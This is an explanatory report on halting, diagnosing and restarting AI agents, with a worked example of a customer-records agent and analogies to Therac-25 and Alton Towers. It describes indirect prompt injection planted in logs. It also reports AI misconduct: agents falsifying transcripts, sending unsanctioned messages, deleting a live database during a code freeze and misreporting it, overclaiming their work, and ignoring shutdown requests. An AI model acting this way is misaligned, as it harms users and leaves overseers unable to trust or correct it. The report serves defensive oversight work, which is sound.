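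Someone should close the folder, but the agent can leave that to the operator. The agent can name the file in its report, and the operator can then run a small script that makes the folder private. Preparing the script in advance removes most of the delay. This works best for steps that do little damage if they turn out to be unnecessary, such as closing a folder, which inconveniences a few people for an hour. Restoring 3,000 customer records to a live database by mistake could overwrite newer entries and bring back real duplicates, so that kind of repair should wait for the diagnosis.

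A system that misreads its situation can cause further harm when it tries to correct it, as happened in a collision in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over out of traffic with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet before it stopped again.

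In this report's terms, the second movement was a resumption without confirmation. The designers had a reasonable motive for allowing it, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers other people, and pulling over is right after most minor bumps. But a human driver would normally look first. The software moved off again on a false assumption, as the driver at Purley did.

Under the rules in the table, the car would have stayed where it was until a person had looked at the scene and permitted it to move. This would leave cars blocking the road for some minutes after collisions in which nobody was hurt. I think that is acceptable when the system has just hit something and cannot reliably identify what it hit. The case is weaker for a car that has merely stopped because a sensor is dirty. In either case, the person needs to see the relevant parts of the scene, because a remote operator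 who could not see the woman under the car might have permitted the same movement.

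## Diagnosing the fault without changing anything

With the customer-records agent in safe mode, the operator has to find out what went wrong with its deletions. The quickest ways are to ask the agent, query the database, or restore last night's backup and see what was missing. All of these can alter the system being investigated. A question adds text to the agent's context, a heavy query slows down the database the sales staff are using, and a restore may overwrite the records that show how the deletions happened.

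### Three strengths of read-only access

An investigation can be read-only because the investigator has been told not to write to the live system, has no means of writing to it, or works on a copy cut off from it.

An instruction not to make changes is the weakest of these safeguards. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) had eight models investigate faults in cloud systems using logs that contained planted commands. When the prompt allowed fixes, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials. When the prompt told the models to report their findings and carry out no fixes, seven of the eight issued it in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. The test harness intercepted the commands, so they did no damage. Llama 3.3 is now an old model and newer ones would probably do better, but the instruction still only makes changes less likely.

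Read-only tools and credentials guarantee that the investigator cannot write to the system, as they do in safe mode. Shah argues that an agent able only to read logs and describe resources could not be exploited to run programs or gain privileges, though the experiment did not test such an agent. But the investigator's queries still reach the live system and can slow it down or expose private data. The data also keep changing as customers update their details, so two queries an hour apart may return different results.

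A mistaken deletion does no harm on a copy with no connection to the live system, because the operator can make another copy. The operator can also try things that would be reckless on the real database, such as running the agent's matching rule again.

A copy of a system's records can be incomplete or contain false entries. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked from copied records, including about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. It estimates that these held a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions.

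The customer-records operator can work out which deletions were wrong from a copy of the database, but needs limited access to the live system to check whether the 40 queued deletions are still waiting.

### How reading can change things

Some requests change a system's state even when the person making them only wants to look. Opening a message may mark it as read, and reading a job from a queue may remove it. A cache stores a copy of whatever somebody fetches through it. The cache that METR helped to examine held about 20 million files and directories, most apparently left behind by agents' requests. The operator can guard against such changes by permitting only a short list of requests, after trying each on a test system and comparing the system's state before and after. For the queued deletions, the list should include a command that displays the queue without removing anything from it.

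Reading can also overload a system. According to METR, OpenAI's agents sent so many requests to the internal store from which they download software that they caused an outage on 4 July 2026. Those agents were not diagnosing anything, but a diagnostic agent can send requests just as quickly. It should query a copy of the database where possible, and the operator should limit the number and length of any queries on the live one.

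The logs that explain a fault often contain secrets. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs among the things investigators need, and warns that some of this information, such as users' prompts, is sensitive. One safeguard is to give the investigator a reduced record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that records hold identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full content. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and it changes if the data change. The paper recommends this to limit storage costs, but it can also keep customers' details away from the model doing the diagnosis. Hashing a postcode would not hide it, though, because a computer can quickly hash every postcode in the country and look for the match. Replacing each distinct value with its own random code is safer, and still shows when two records share a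 surname.

An attacker can also plant instructions in a log for the model to read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. This takes no special access, because software often copies a user's input into the log when it causes an error. In the customer database, someone could enter an instruction as their own name.

Automatic filters are a poor safeguard on their own. Microsoft's filter flagged one of Shah's 32 planted texts, and Google's flagged none. Labelling the log as untrusted helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that labels and warnings do not create a hard security boundary. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping raw outside text away from the model and blocking by default any instruction that the system traces to such text. Cleaning the logs first has some experimental support. *Securing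 and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes work in which a filter based on the logs' structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance.

For the customer-records agent, a small program could extract the time, record number and type of each action and pass only those to the model. But the cause may lie in the free text the program leaves out, so a person has to read that text.

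Logs can prompt a model to act even when nobody has planted anything in them. Shah also gave the models harmless logs, some of which described finished repairs. When allowed to fix things, Llama issued dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 9. None of the models did so when told only to report. The customer-records log contains 3,000 delete commands, which is a good reason not to show it to any model that can still delete.

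### Keeping the evidence intact

Police investigators have a similar problem with a seized computer, because switching it on changes files and dates. They connect its disk through a write blocker, a device or program that passes on read requests and blocks write requests. They then copy the whole disk, check that the hashes of the original and the copy match, and work on the copy. If someone later questions the evidence, the investigators can calculate the hash again to show that nothing has changed.

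The operator can do much the same for an agent. Before anybody questions the agent, the operator should save its context, instructions and permissions, the model version, the harness and database logs, the queue, and the last backup from before the deletions. The copies belong in storage that the agent cannot write to. Matching hashes show that the files haven't changed since they were copied, but not that the original records were accurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The operator should therefore compare the agent's record with one that the agent could not reach, such as the database's own log.

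Repairs can destroy evidence too. According to text quoted by The Stack, a rollback on Replit, a platform for building software with an AI agent, reverts the code, the database and the conversation with the agent. Someone who rolls back to recover lost data before investigating may therefore erase the conversation that would explain how the data was lost.

OpenAI's response to the outage of 4 July 2026 also erased some evidence. The company paused a number of evaluations, fixed a vulnerability in its software store and switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July. By OpenAI's account, the switch erased messages that agents had been leaving for one another. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging unsanctioned messages again. METR saw no message-board activity from between 26 June and 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical had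 happened in that time. The erased messages might have shown that the agents' cooperation needed attention as well as the software, but it is unknown whether they would have changed the decision to restart.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions, to investigate without delay after reporting a serious incident. But under paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 73*, they must not alter the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes" without first informing the authorities. Rewriting the system's instructions, clearing its memory or retraining its model could each have that effect.

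The provider must inform the authorities but need not wait for their permission. It may send an incomplete first report if necessary to report on time, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair for long. The rule covers alterations made as part of an investigation, but its wording leaves unclear whether an emergency measure, such as withdrawing the system's credentials, would count. A provider can largely avoid this problem by saving a record of the permissions before changing them. The rule is unlikely to apply to an agent that tidies customer records, but the order it requires is sensible there too.

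### Asking the halted agent

The halted agent still has the context in which it chose the deletions, so it may have information that nobody else has, but its account can be wrong. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to a post of his quoted by the AI Incident Database.

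In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that the agent had hallucinated and that the company had since made it search Replit's documentation. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also separated development databases from live ones and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

Whether a rollback would work depended on Replit's product, so the agent could not find out by examining its own reasoning. Reading the documentation is a good way to answer that kind of question, but it would not have explained why the agent deleted the database.

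An agent can also have a false record of what it did. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly retells a user's since-deleted account of how Google's Gemini CLI agent lost his files. The agent tried to create a folder, did not notice that the command had failed, and moved the files to a place that did not exist. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in the folder it remembered creating. Vanlightly doubts that an agent with such a false record should attempt a repair at all.

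These are single cases, and the research on models' accounts of their reasoning is more mixed. The most favourable result comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found across 18 models that a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. A model therefore seems to have some knowledge of itself that an outside observer lacks, which is a reason to ask the halted agent before discarding its context.

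A model can be good at a task but bad at describing how it does it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed models as they learned a decision task. Between two points in one model's training, its decision score rose only moderately, to 0.92, while the accuracy of its self-descriptions rose sharply, to 0.83. The earlier version made fairly good decisions but described them poorly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may influence the decision, and that explanations can vary from one run to the next.

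Agents' reports of what they have done can also be inaccurate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. More capable agents are not necessarily more candid. In *CURA* (2026), a weaker agent solved 113 of 361 tasks and declared failure 142 times, while a stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although it left 71 unsolved. This compares only two agents, but it is a reason not to trust a report just because a capable model produced it.

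The harness can make an agent's reports more accurate. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, but reported the failure honestly when the harness told them about it plainly. So if the customer-records agent isn't allowed to read the mailbox, the harness should return an explicit refusal rather than an empty result, which the agent could take to mean that no emails exist.

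The operator can question the halted agent without disturbing it, because the agent's context is text and can be copied. The operator loads the copy into a separate session, asks a question and then discards the session. Repeating the question in several such sessions takes little effort, and if the agent gives a different reason each time, none of the reasons deserves much weight.

### A fresh copy, a different model or a person

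A fresh copy is the same model started with an empty context and given the log to review. It can be a better judge than the halted agent because models rate actions more leniently when those actions appear in their own part of the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and other actions placed either inside or outside that part. In one test, models rated a working code patch (a proposed change to a program) above a faulty one about 99% of the time when the operator's message presented the patches, but 92% of the time when the model had written the patch in its previous turn. In another setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Telling a model outright that it had written the code had little effect, and more reasoning did not consistently help.

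A fresh copy still has the same training, so it may find the same matching rule reasonable. METR had a related problem when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the main set, 122 came from agents running on that same model. The instances doing the analysis started with fresh contexts, but they often adopted the reviewed agent's point of view without questioning it.

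A different model is less likely to share the blind spot, but finding the step where a long run went wrong is difficult for any model. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even frontier models did badly at this on a standard benchmark. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), switching to a more capable model, GPT-5.1, did not consistently improve the results, partly because some runs had several steps that could plausibly count as the failure.

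A better method seems to help more. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, marked the critical step by hand in 170 failed runs. Their system writes down conditions that a correct run should meet, checks each step against them and passes a log of the violations to a model that judges where the run failed. On average, it was 75% better than earlier methods at locating the critical step. For the customer-records agent, one condition could be that every deleted record matches a surviving one in first name, surname and date of birth. An ordinary program can check this for all 3,000 deletions without a model.

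People have better judgement than AI analysts but far less time. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' mistakes, but that the work would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. In the much smaller customer-records case, models can suggest where to look and a program can count the records, which leaves the operator free to read the disputed ones and decide what counts as a duplicate.

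### The questions a diagnosis must answer

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the July investigation. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement did not cover whether the safeguards had worked or how to correct the behaviour. An operator deciding on a restart needs answers to those two questions as well.

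| Question | Where to look | Answer for the customer-records agent |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The database and mail logs | It deleted 3,000 records and sent one email |
| What might still happen? | The live queue and list of scheduled jobs | 40 deletions are waiting, on hold |
| What caused the fault? | The query that selected the records | It treated relatives at one address as duplicates |
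| Which results are wrong? | The backup from before the deletions | 180 of the 3,000 deletions |
| Was the monitor right? | Its stated reason, checked against the records | Yes |
| Did the safeguards work in time? | The time between the first wrong deletion and the halt | No, the halt came late |
| Could the fault exist elsewhere? | Other agents with the same instructions | Any that use the same matching rule |
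| How would a repair show that it works? | A trial on the copy | The new rule must keep all 180 relatives |

The halted agent had said that it matched customers by name and postcode, but the query in the log compared only the surname and postcode. The agent's account was roughly true, and the operator would have missed this important detail without reading the query. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites advice to tie an agent's reports to the commands it ran, the changes it made and the resulting state of the system, as the operator did here.

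To find the wrong deletions, the operator ran a script on a copy of the backup. The script compared the first name and date of birth in each deleted record with those in the record the agent had kept. They matched in 2,820 cases. An employee read the records in the other 180 cases and found parents, children and spouses living at the same address.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of incidents into system-related, contextual and cognitive factors, and counts misunderstanding a user's request as cognitive. The agent did misunderstand what a duplicate was, but the employee had never defined one. A new instruction would correct this agent's rule, but the next vague request could still go wrong in another way.

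The monitor was right this time, but a diagnosis must allow for a false alarm, because a reviewer told to find the mistake may report one even in a sound run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tests for this with a benchmark of 1,423 agent runs, 538 of which contain no failure. The operator should ask the reviewing model whether there was a fault before asking where it was.

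The monitor was also late. If the mistakes were spread evenly, with 6% of the deletions wrong, the chance that the first 50 were all correct was 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. Checking them would therefore have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, 2,950 deletions before the halt.

At the same rate, about 420 of the 7,000 deletions the agent had queued or planned would also have been wrong. The operator can check all 7,000 by running the same script on the copy before anyone decides what to do with them.

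## Which saved state the system restarts from

The diagnosis showed that the customer-records agent had matched people by surname and postcode, and that 180 of its 3,000 deletions were wrong. The operator now has to choose which saved state the agent restarts from. The newest one preserves the most work, but it may contain the mistake that led to the halt.

### Four starting points

| Starting point | When it is right | What it loses | For the customer-records agent |
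|---|---|---|---|
| The point of the halt | The halt was false, or somebody has fixed a cause outside the agent | No work, but any error in the context remains | It would carry on with the faulty list |
| An earlier checkpoint | A checkpoint exists from before the fault | All the agent's reasoning since then | The checkpoint must predate the comparison of records |
| The same data with a new plan | People can check the results separately from the plan | The old plan, and the time spent checking | The 2,820 correct deletions stand, and the agent plans the rest again |
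| A clean start | Nobody can tell when the fault entered | Everything the agent had worked out, sound or not | Somebody must tell the new run about the email |

The checkpoint has to come from before the fault, which can occur long before the first damage. The agent had already compared the records and listed 10,000 deletions before it deleted anything, so if it were restored to a checkpoint from just before the first deletion, it would start on the same list.

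The agent's restored notes would also be out of date. They would show 10,000 duplicates and no email sent, while the database would have 3,000 fewer records and the email would have been delivered.

For the customer records, it seems best for the company to keep the 2,820 correct deletions, restore the other 180 records, and have the agent make a new plan for the remaining work under a better rule.

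### A saved state may not be fit to use

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, distinguish what a system has saved from what it may reuse. In their example, an agent saves an approved document as checkpoint A and then an experimental edit as checkpoint B. B fails a required check, and soon afterwards a tool call fails. A program that always restores the newest checkpoint would restore B, even though A is the newest checkpoint that the evidence supports.

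After choosing A, the system must still decide what the agent may do next, which Zhang and Liu call the route. Continuing routes include retrying, rolling back, resuming and replanning. Withholding routes stop the work or pass the decision to a person. The system must either grant permission for one specific pair (b, r), where b is a saved state and r is a continuing route, or withhold permission. A grant is correct only if current evidence supports b and the rules allow r from b. For example, document A may be sound, but nobody may know whether the failed tool call changed something elsewhere. Retrying could then make the same change twice, so the rules may allow no continuing route.

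The first of Zhang and Liu's four studies compared their method with one that always restores the newest checkpoint, using 16 scripted scenarios. In 12 of them, the newest checkpoint was eligible and both methods chose it. In the other four, the rules excluded the newest checkpoint, and only Zhang and Liu's method chose the eligible one. In the study with documents written by a language model, their method chose correctly in all 20 cases and the other method in none.

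In all 24 of these pairs, both methods still ended with a valid document, but the tasks were small and a repair step corrected the bad version before anyone used it. An agent that starts from a bad plan and deletes live records does its damage before any repair. A good final result is therefore weak evidence that the restart was sound.

Another study measured how much work checkpoints save. Restarting from the beginning took 2, 4 or 8 extra actions, depending on how late the failure came, while restoring a checkpoint always took one. Both restoring methods did equally well here, so the saving came from having checkpoints rather than from choosing carefully among them.

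The last study tested whether the system withholds permission when it should, using 18 cases in groups of three. In each group, one case required the system to continue, one had expired evidence, and one had an external action whose outcome was unresolved. Across 36 main runs, the system granted permission in all 12 that required it and refused in the 24 that required refusal. Without the cases that required permission, a system that always refused would have passed.

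Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and the checks themselves, so the perfect scores show only that their software follows its rules, not that people can write the right rules for a real system. They also didn't compare the software with existing workflow software. For the customer records, the hard part was finding out which deletions were sound, and no checkpoint manager could have done that from the saved files alone.

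In a further test, when the component being inspected could also supply the policy it was checked against, the check passed a run that had departed from the intended policy. The check detected the departure when the caller kept its own copy of the policy, but only after the action had taken effect. An operator should therefore keep the approved restart plan where the restarted agent and its harness cannot rewrite it.

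### Why old permission has to lapse

The 40 queued deletions passed the harness's permission check before the halt. Since then, the operator has learnt that the rule behind them was wrong, and customers may have changed their details. The earlier check is therefore weak evidence that the deletions are acceptable now.

*HALO* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents whose conditions change quickly, such as those that fly drones. One response from such an agent might contain a notice to the operator, a sensor report, a flight command, and a status message that depends on the command. If the map changes, HALO withholds the command and the status message but lets the notice and the report through. It checks each action on arrival and again just before sending it.

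HALO never revives a blocked action. A replacement must enter as a new candidate, with current evidence and a new permit that allows one dispatch, and go through every check again. Under this rule, the 40 deletions would stay blocked after the halt was lifted, and the agent would have to propose each one again.

In a replay of model responses, HALO without its final check let through all 72 actions that relied on outdated conditions, and the full version let through none. Both versions kept all 248 parts that were still valid, whereas rejecting the whole response kept none. In simulated flights, all 50 outdated commands reached the autopilot without the final check, and none did with it. In ten trials on a small physical drone, HALO withheld every outdated command and accepted every fresh replacement. The checks took well under a millisecond, excluding the time to evaluate the rules for each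 kind of action.

HALO relies on a trusted set of rules and accurate information about current conditions. If the rules defined duplicates as any records that share a surname and postcode, a fresh admission check would approve the wrong deletions again. Someone has to correct the rule before the new check can prevent them.

Permission can also change while an agent waits. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that find another way to finish a task after a tool fails, and may drop a required protection in the process. Its framework, ARGUS, keeps the security requirements separate from the agent's plan. ARGUS tries a proposed recovery plan in an isolated environment, then issues a single-use identifier tied to the conditions it observed. It checks the requirements again before each real action.

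Ma and colleagues tested changing authorisation in 448 scripted cases involving files, uploads, databases and payments. They compared two versions of the framework. Both detected when a file or a payment amount had changed since the plan, but only one rechecked whether the permission was still valid. In 112 cases for each version, the authorisation changed between the recovery plan and its execution because somebody had revoked it, it had expired, or the service that confirms it was unavailable. The version that rechecked permission rejected all 112 operations, while the other rejected none. The version that rechecked also completed all 16 recoveries in which the permission was still valid.

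These cases were scripted and ran on one machine, so they don't show how quickly a revocation would reach a large company's systems. But the comparison strongly supports checking permission at the moment the agent acts. Without that check, an operator could easily approve a restart plan at noon, withdraw approval at one, and find at two that the agent had carried it out anyway.

Refusing an action can leave legitimate work unfinished. Ma and colleagues also measured this, in 864 runs with four language models, comparing a framework that only blocked unsafe actions with one that also explained which requirement was missing and how to meet it. Neither version allowed any loss of protection. When protective services failed, GPT-4o mini, an older model, completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with explanations. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while the other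 two models gained little. So if the harness refuses a deletion after the restart, it should tell the agent that the first name and date of birth must match.

### Actions caught by the halt

The operator can cancel an in-flight action, let it finish, or compensate for it afterwards. Cancelling works only if the action has not started. If it has, letting it finish may do less harm than stopping it partway, as when a program has removed rows from one table but not yet written them to another. Compensating means offsetting the effect with a further action, such as refunding a payment. It seldom reverses the effect completely, since a customer refunded after a week has still gone that week without the money.

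The hardest case is an action whose outcome nobody knows. Suppose the harness sends a request and the connection drops before the reply arrives. Resending the request may carry out the action twice, while doing nothing may leave it undone. The operator should first check the receiving system's records with a read-only query.

Unique request identifiers make a repeat safe when the receiving system supports them:

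1. Before sending a request, the harness gives the intended action an identifier and records it.
2. The receiving system stores the identifier together with the result.
3. If the harness sends the request again, it uses the same identifier.
4. The receiving system recognises the identifier and returns the stored result without acting again.

The harness must keep its record of identifiers outside the state it restores. Otherwise, returning to an earlier checkpoint erases the record, and the agent sends the same email under a new identifier. Zhang and Liu keep their ledger of attempted actions outside the restored state for a similar reason. An agent that replans may also word the email differently, so the harness has to tie the identifier to the email's purpose, such as "notify the sales team about clean-up 12", rather than its text. Receiving systems often discard identifiers after a while,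 which could happen before a long halt ends.

HALO's single-use permits prevent the harness from dispatching the same approved action twice, but they don't show whether a dispatched action succeeded. If no reply came, the operator still needs the receiving system's records to find out.

For the customer-records agent, the operator should cancel all 40 queued deletions. At the earlier error rate of 6%, about two of them are wrong, and the new plan will include the valid ones again with little extra work.

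Then the operator restores only the 180 wrongly deleted records from the backup. The operator needs to check each one first, because an employee may have created a new record for a customer who phoned after the deletion.

The operator should clear the queue and any pending retries before restoring anything. Otherwise, an old deletion request could run after a record has been restored and delete it again. Repeating a deletion normally has no further effect, but it does if the record has been restored in between.

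Nobody can cancel the email. The operator marks it as sent in the ledger, so the harness blocks a second copy. If the email gave a wrong count of duplicates, the company should send a correction, which is a new action with its own identifier.

### A context that brings the fault back

The operator could keep the agent's old context and add a note that the matching rule was wrong. This is quick and might work, but the model would read the note alongside the old rule, the reasoning behind it, a list of 6,960 further deletions and thousands of delete commands that succeeded. Models also tend to judge their own earlier actions leniently, as the experiments on self-attribution bias found. A later compaction of the context might also remove the note and keep the list.

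An empty context is safer, but the harness may load long-term memory into it. If the agent saved "same surname and postcode means same customer", the new run will start with that rule. The operator should set aside every memory written since the fault began, keeping copies as evidence. Sometimes the cause is in the data, such as an instruction that somebody entered as a customer's name. An agent with an empty context would read that instruction again as soon as it opened the database, so the operator has to remove the instruction or keep that field from the model.

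Zhang and Liu note that an agent's memory can refer to an older version of its work or conflict with a later check, but they did not test ways to resolve such conflicts. They also propose, but did not test, a handover package that gives a new run the approved starting point, the relevant files, the next step and any open questions. For the customer records, it could list the deletions that stand, the 180 restored records, the new matching rule and the email already sent. The operator should write it from the database log and the diagnosis, because a summary by the halted agent could repeat the same mistake.

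### Whether the system should learn from the halt

A company that trains its own model might want to use the halted run as training data. The model could learn from it that relatives who share an address are not duplicates. It could also learn which behaviour triggers the monitor, and then evade detection while still making the same mistake.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more numerical reward. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time spent walking out, going out earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay inside even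 though the company wants it to go out. A more capable system might learn to disable the off switch.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

They prove that Q-learning, a standard method, has this property. Q-learning estimates the value Q of each action in each situation. After an action that earns a reward r and leads to a situation s′, it moves the estimate towards

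r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is a discount on future rewards and the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′. Because the formula uses the best available action, it doesn't matter if a person forced the robot to do something else. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, so a forced shutdown lowers the estimate of whatever led to it.

In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample for Sarsa, the best behaviour is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 when interruptions take effect at least half the time. Another option is worth 1.8 and never leads to an interruption, so the agent learns to prefer it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by changing Sarsa's learning update to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Their proofs require a finite number of situations and an agent that keeps trying every action in each of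 them.

Today's language-model agents don't meet these conditions. An agent hardly ever sees the same context twice, and developers commonly train such agents with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a model towards behaviour that earned more reward. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient and Sarsa among the methods that are not safely interruptible without modification. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that an agent's incentive to avoid interventions depends on the quantity its training method optimises. Simply maximising total reward leaves that incentive in place, and the usual division between methods that learn from their own behaviour and methods that don't is a poor guide to whether it remains.

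A language model in use usually doesn't update its weights after a halt either, so it cannot learn to avoid halts the way the warehouse robot does. It may still fail to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven models a way to verify that the requests were genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and the worst model failed in 11.7% of cases on one set. Some models verified the request but carried on, citing unfinished work, though this may not have been the real reason. This behaviour required no learning during the test, so even a training method that satisfied Orseau and Armstrong's definition might not remove it.

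Their approach also assumes that the designers gave the agent the correct reward for its task. The robot was right to go outside, and the rain was the only problem. After a safety halt, the task itself may be wrong, for example because nobody defined what counts as a duplicate, and an agent that ignored the halt completely would learn nothing about the mistake.

Leaving halted runs out of the training data doesn't solve this, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that it can introduce a bias of its own. In the earlier illustration, the monitor halted 180 of 200 faulty runs and missed 20. If the company discards the halted runs and rewards the rest for finishing, those 20 count as successes, and the model learns from the faults that the monitor failed to detect.

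When retraining the model, it seems better to grade each deletion than to penalize the model for having been halted. The 180 wrong deletions can serve as examples of mistakes and the 2,820 correct ones as examples of good work. A company that rents its model cannot retrain it this way, but it can add the cases of the 180 family members to the tests that every later version of the agent must pass.

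## What makes a human confirmation count

The operator has repaired the customer database and run the corrected matching rule on the copy's 7,000 remaining records. The rule excluded 420 of them, so someone now has to approve a new plan with 6,580 deletions. A harness can easily require a click for this, but people often click without reading, and a click made that way confirms very little.

### Five conditions, each with a near miss

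The person must perform an act that means "resume" and nothing else. Suppose the halt makes the operator's phone buzz every minute. If the "acknowledge" button both silences the phone and restarts the agent, the operator may press it just to stop the buzzing.

The person who confirms the restart must have authority over the work and use a channel that the agent cannot use. If approval is a message in the company chat, and the agent can post there from the employee's account, the agent could approve its own restart. This is another reason to give the agent its own identity.

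The person confirming the restart must know the diagnosis. A database manager who has read only "agent halted, cause fixed" has the authority to approve the restart but doesn't know enough to make that decision.

The confirmation must state what it permits and when it expires. "Go ahead" could mean 50 deletions or 6,580, today or next month. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that some coding tools separate a single approval from permission for a whole session. According to Anthropic, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules effectively allowed any command.

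Finally, the person must be free to refuse, and the agent must stay halted if nobody answers. A countdown that resumes the work unless somebody objects within ten minutes fails this condition. So does a screen whose only buttons are "resume now" and "resume later".

### The Therac-25 and Alton Towers

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six accidents between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two ways it could stop. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator only had to press P, for "proceed", and the machine carried on with the same settings. The operator could do this several times before the machine suspended treatment.

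On 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the radiation therapy machine paused five seconds into a treatment. The display read "no dose", so the operator pressed P to try again. The machine paused again on each attempt, and after the fifth pause it suspended the treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. The manufacturer's technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single dose.

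The operator acted deliberately and had the authority to continue, but lacked an accurate account of what had happened. Reading the display more carefully would not have helped, because the display was wrong. The machine had also classed a dangerous fault as the minor kind of stop, which made it easy to clear. A halted AI agent should therefore not decide how serious its own halt is.

Therac-25 operators had also grown used to stops. One operator involved in an overdose testified that malfunction messages were common and mostly had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible. Some messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators could not investigate 40 unexplained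 stops a day and also treat patients, so pressing P to proceed became routine.

On 2 June 2015, engineers at the Alton Towers theme park in Staffordshire overrode a correct safety stop on the Smiler rollercoaster, according to the judge's sentencing remarks in *Regina (HSE) v Merlin Attractions Operations Limited* (Chambers, 2016). The ride's control system divides the track into blocks and stops a train before it enters an occupied one. That day, engineers fixed a fault and added a fifth train to the four in use. An empty test train then failed to complete a loop in the wind and rolled back into a dip. When a train with 16 passengers approached, the system stopped it. The engineers who overrode the stop thought it came from the earlier fault and did not realise that there were now five trains. The passenger train hit the empty one at speed, and two young women needed partial leg amputations.

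Investigators found no fault with the track, the cars or the control system, according to *Alton Towers’ owners fined £5million over Smiler crash* (2016), a release from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Cameras covered most of the track, and the engineers would have seen the stationary train if they had checked the control room screens.

The engineers had a correct explanation for one stop and applied it to another. An operator could easily do the same with the database agent, assuming that an afternoon halt was wrong because the monitor had halted it wrongly that morning. A confirmation should therefore rest on evidence about the present halt, which at Alton Towers would have meant looking at the track.

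More people would not necessarily have prevented the crash, since two teams of engineers were already there. Chambers blamed the company for having no structured system, and thought that one overall supervisor and a set procedure for checking the track before a reset could easily have prevented the crash. The engineers may also not have felt free to refuse to reopen the ride. The Week's *Alton Towers owner fined 'record' £5m over Smiler crash* quotes the regulator as finding that they felt pressure to reopen it, and that management had linked bonuses to low downtime.

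### How carefully people check an agent's requests

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's first account of auto mode and 97% in its August 2026 account. These rates don't prove that anyone was careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

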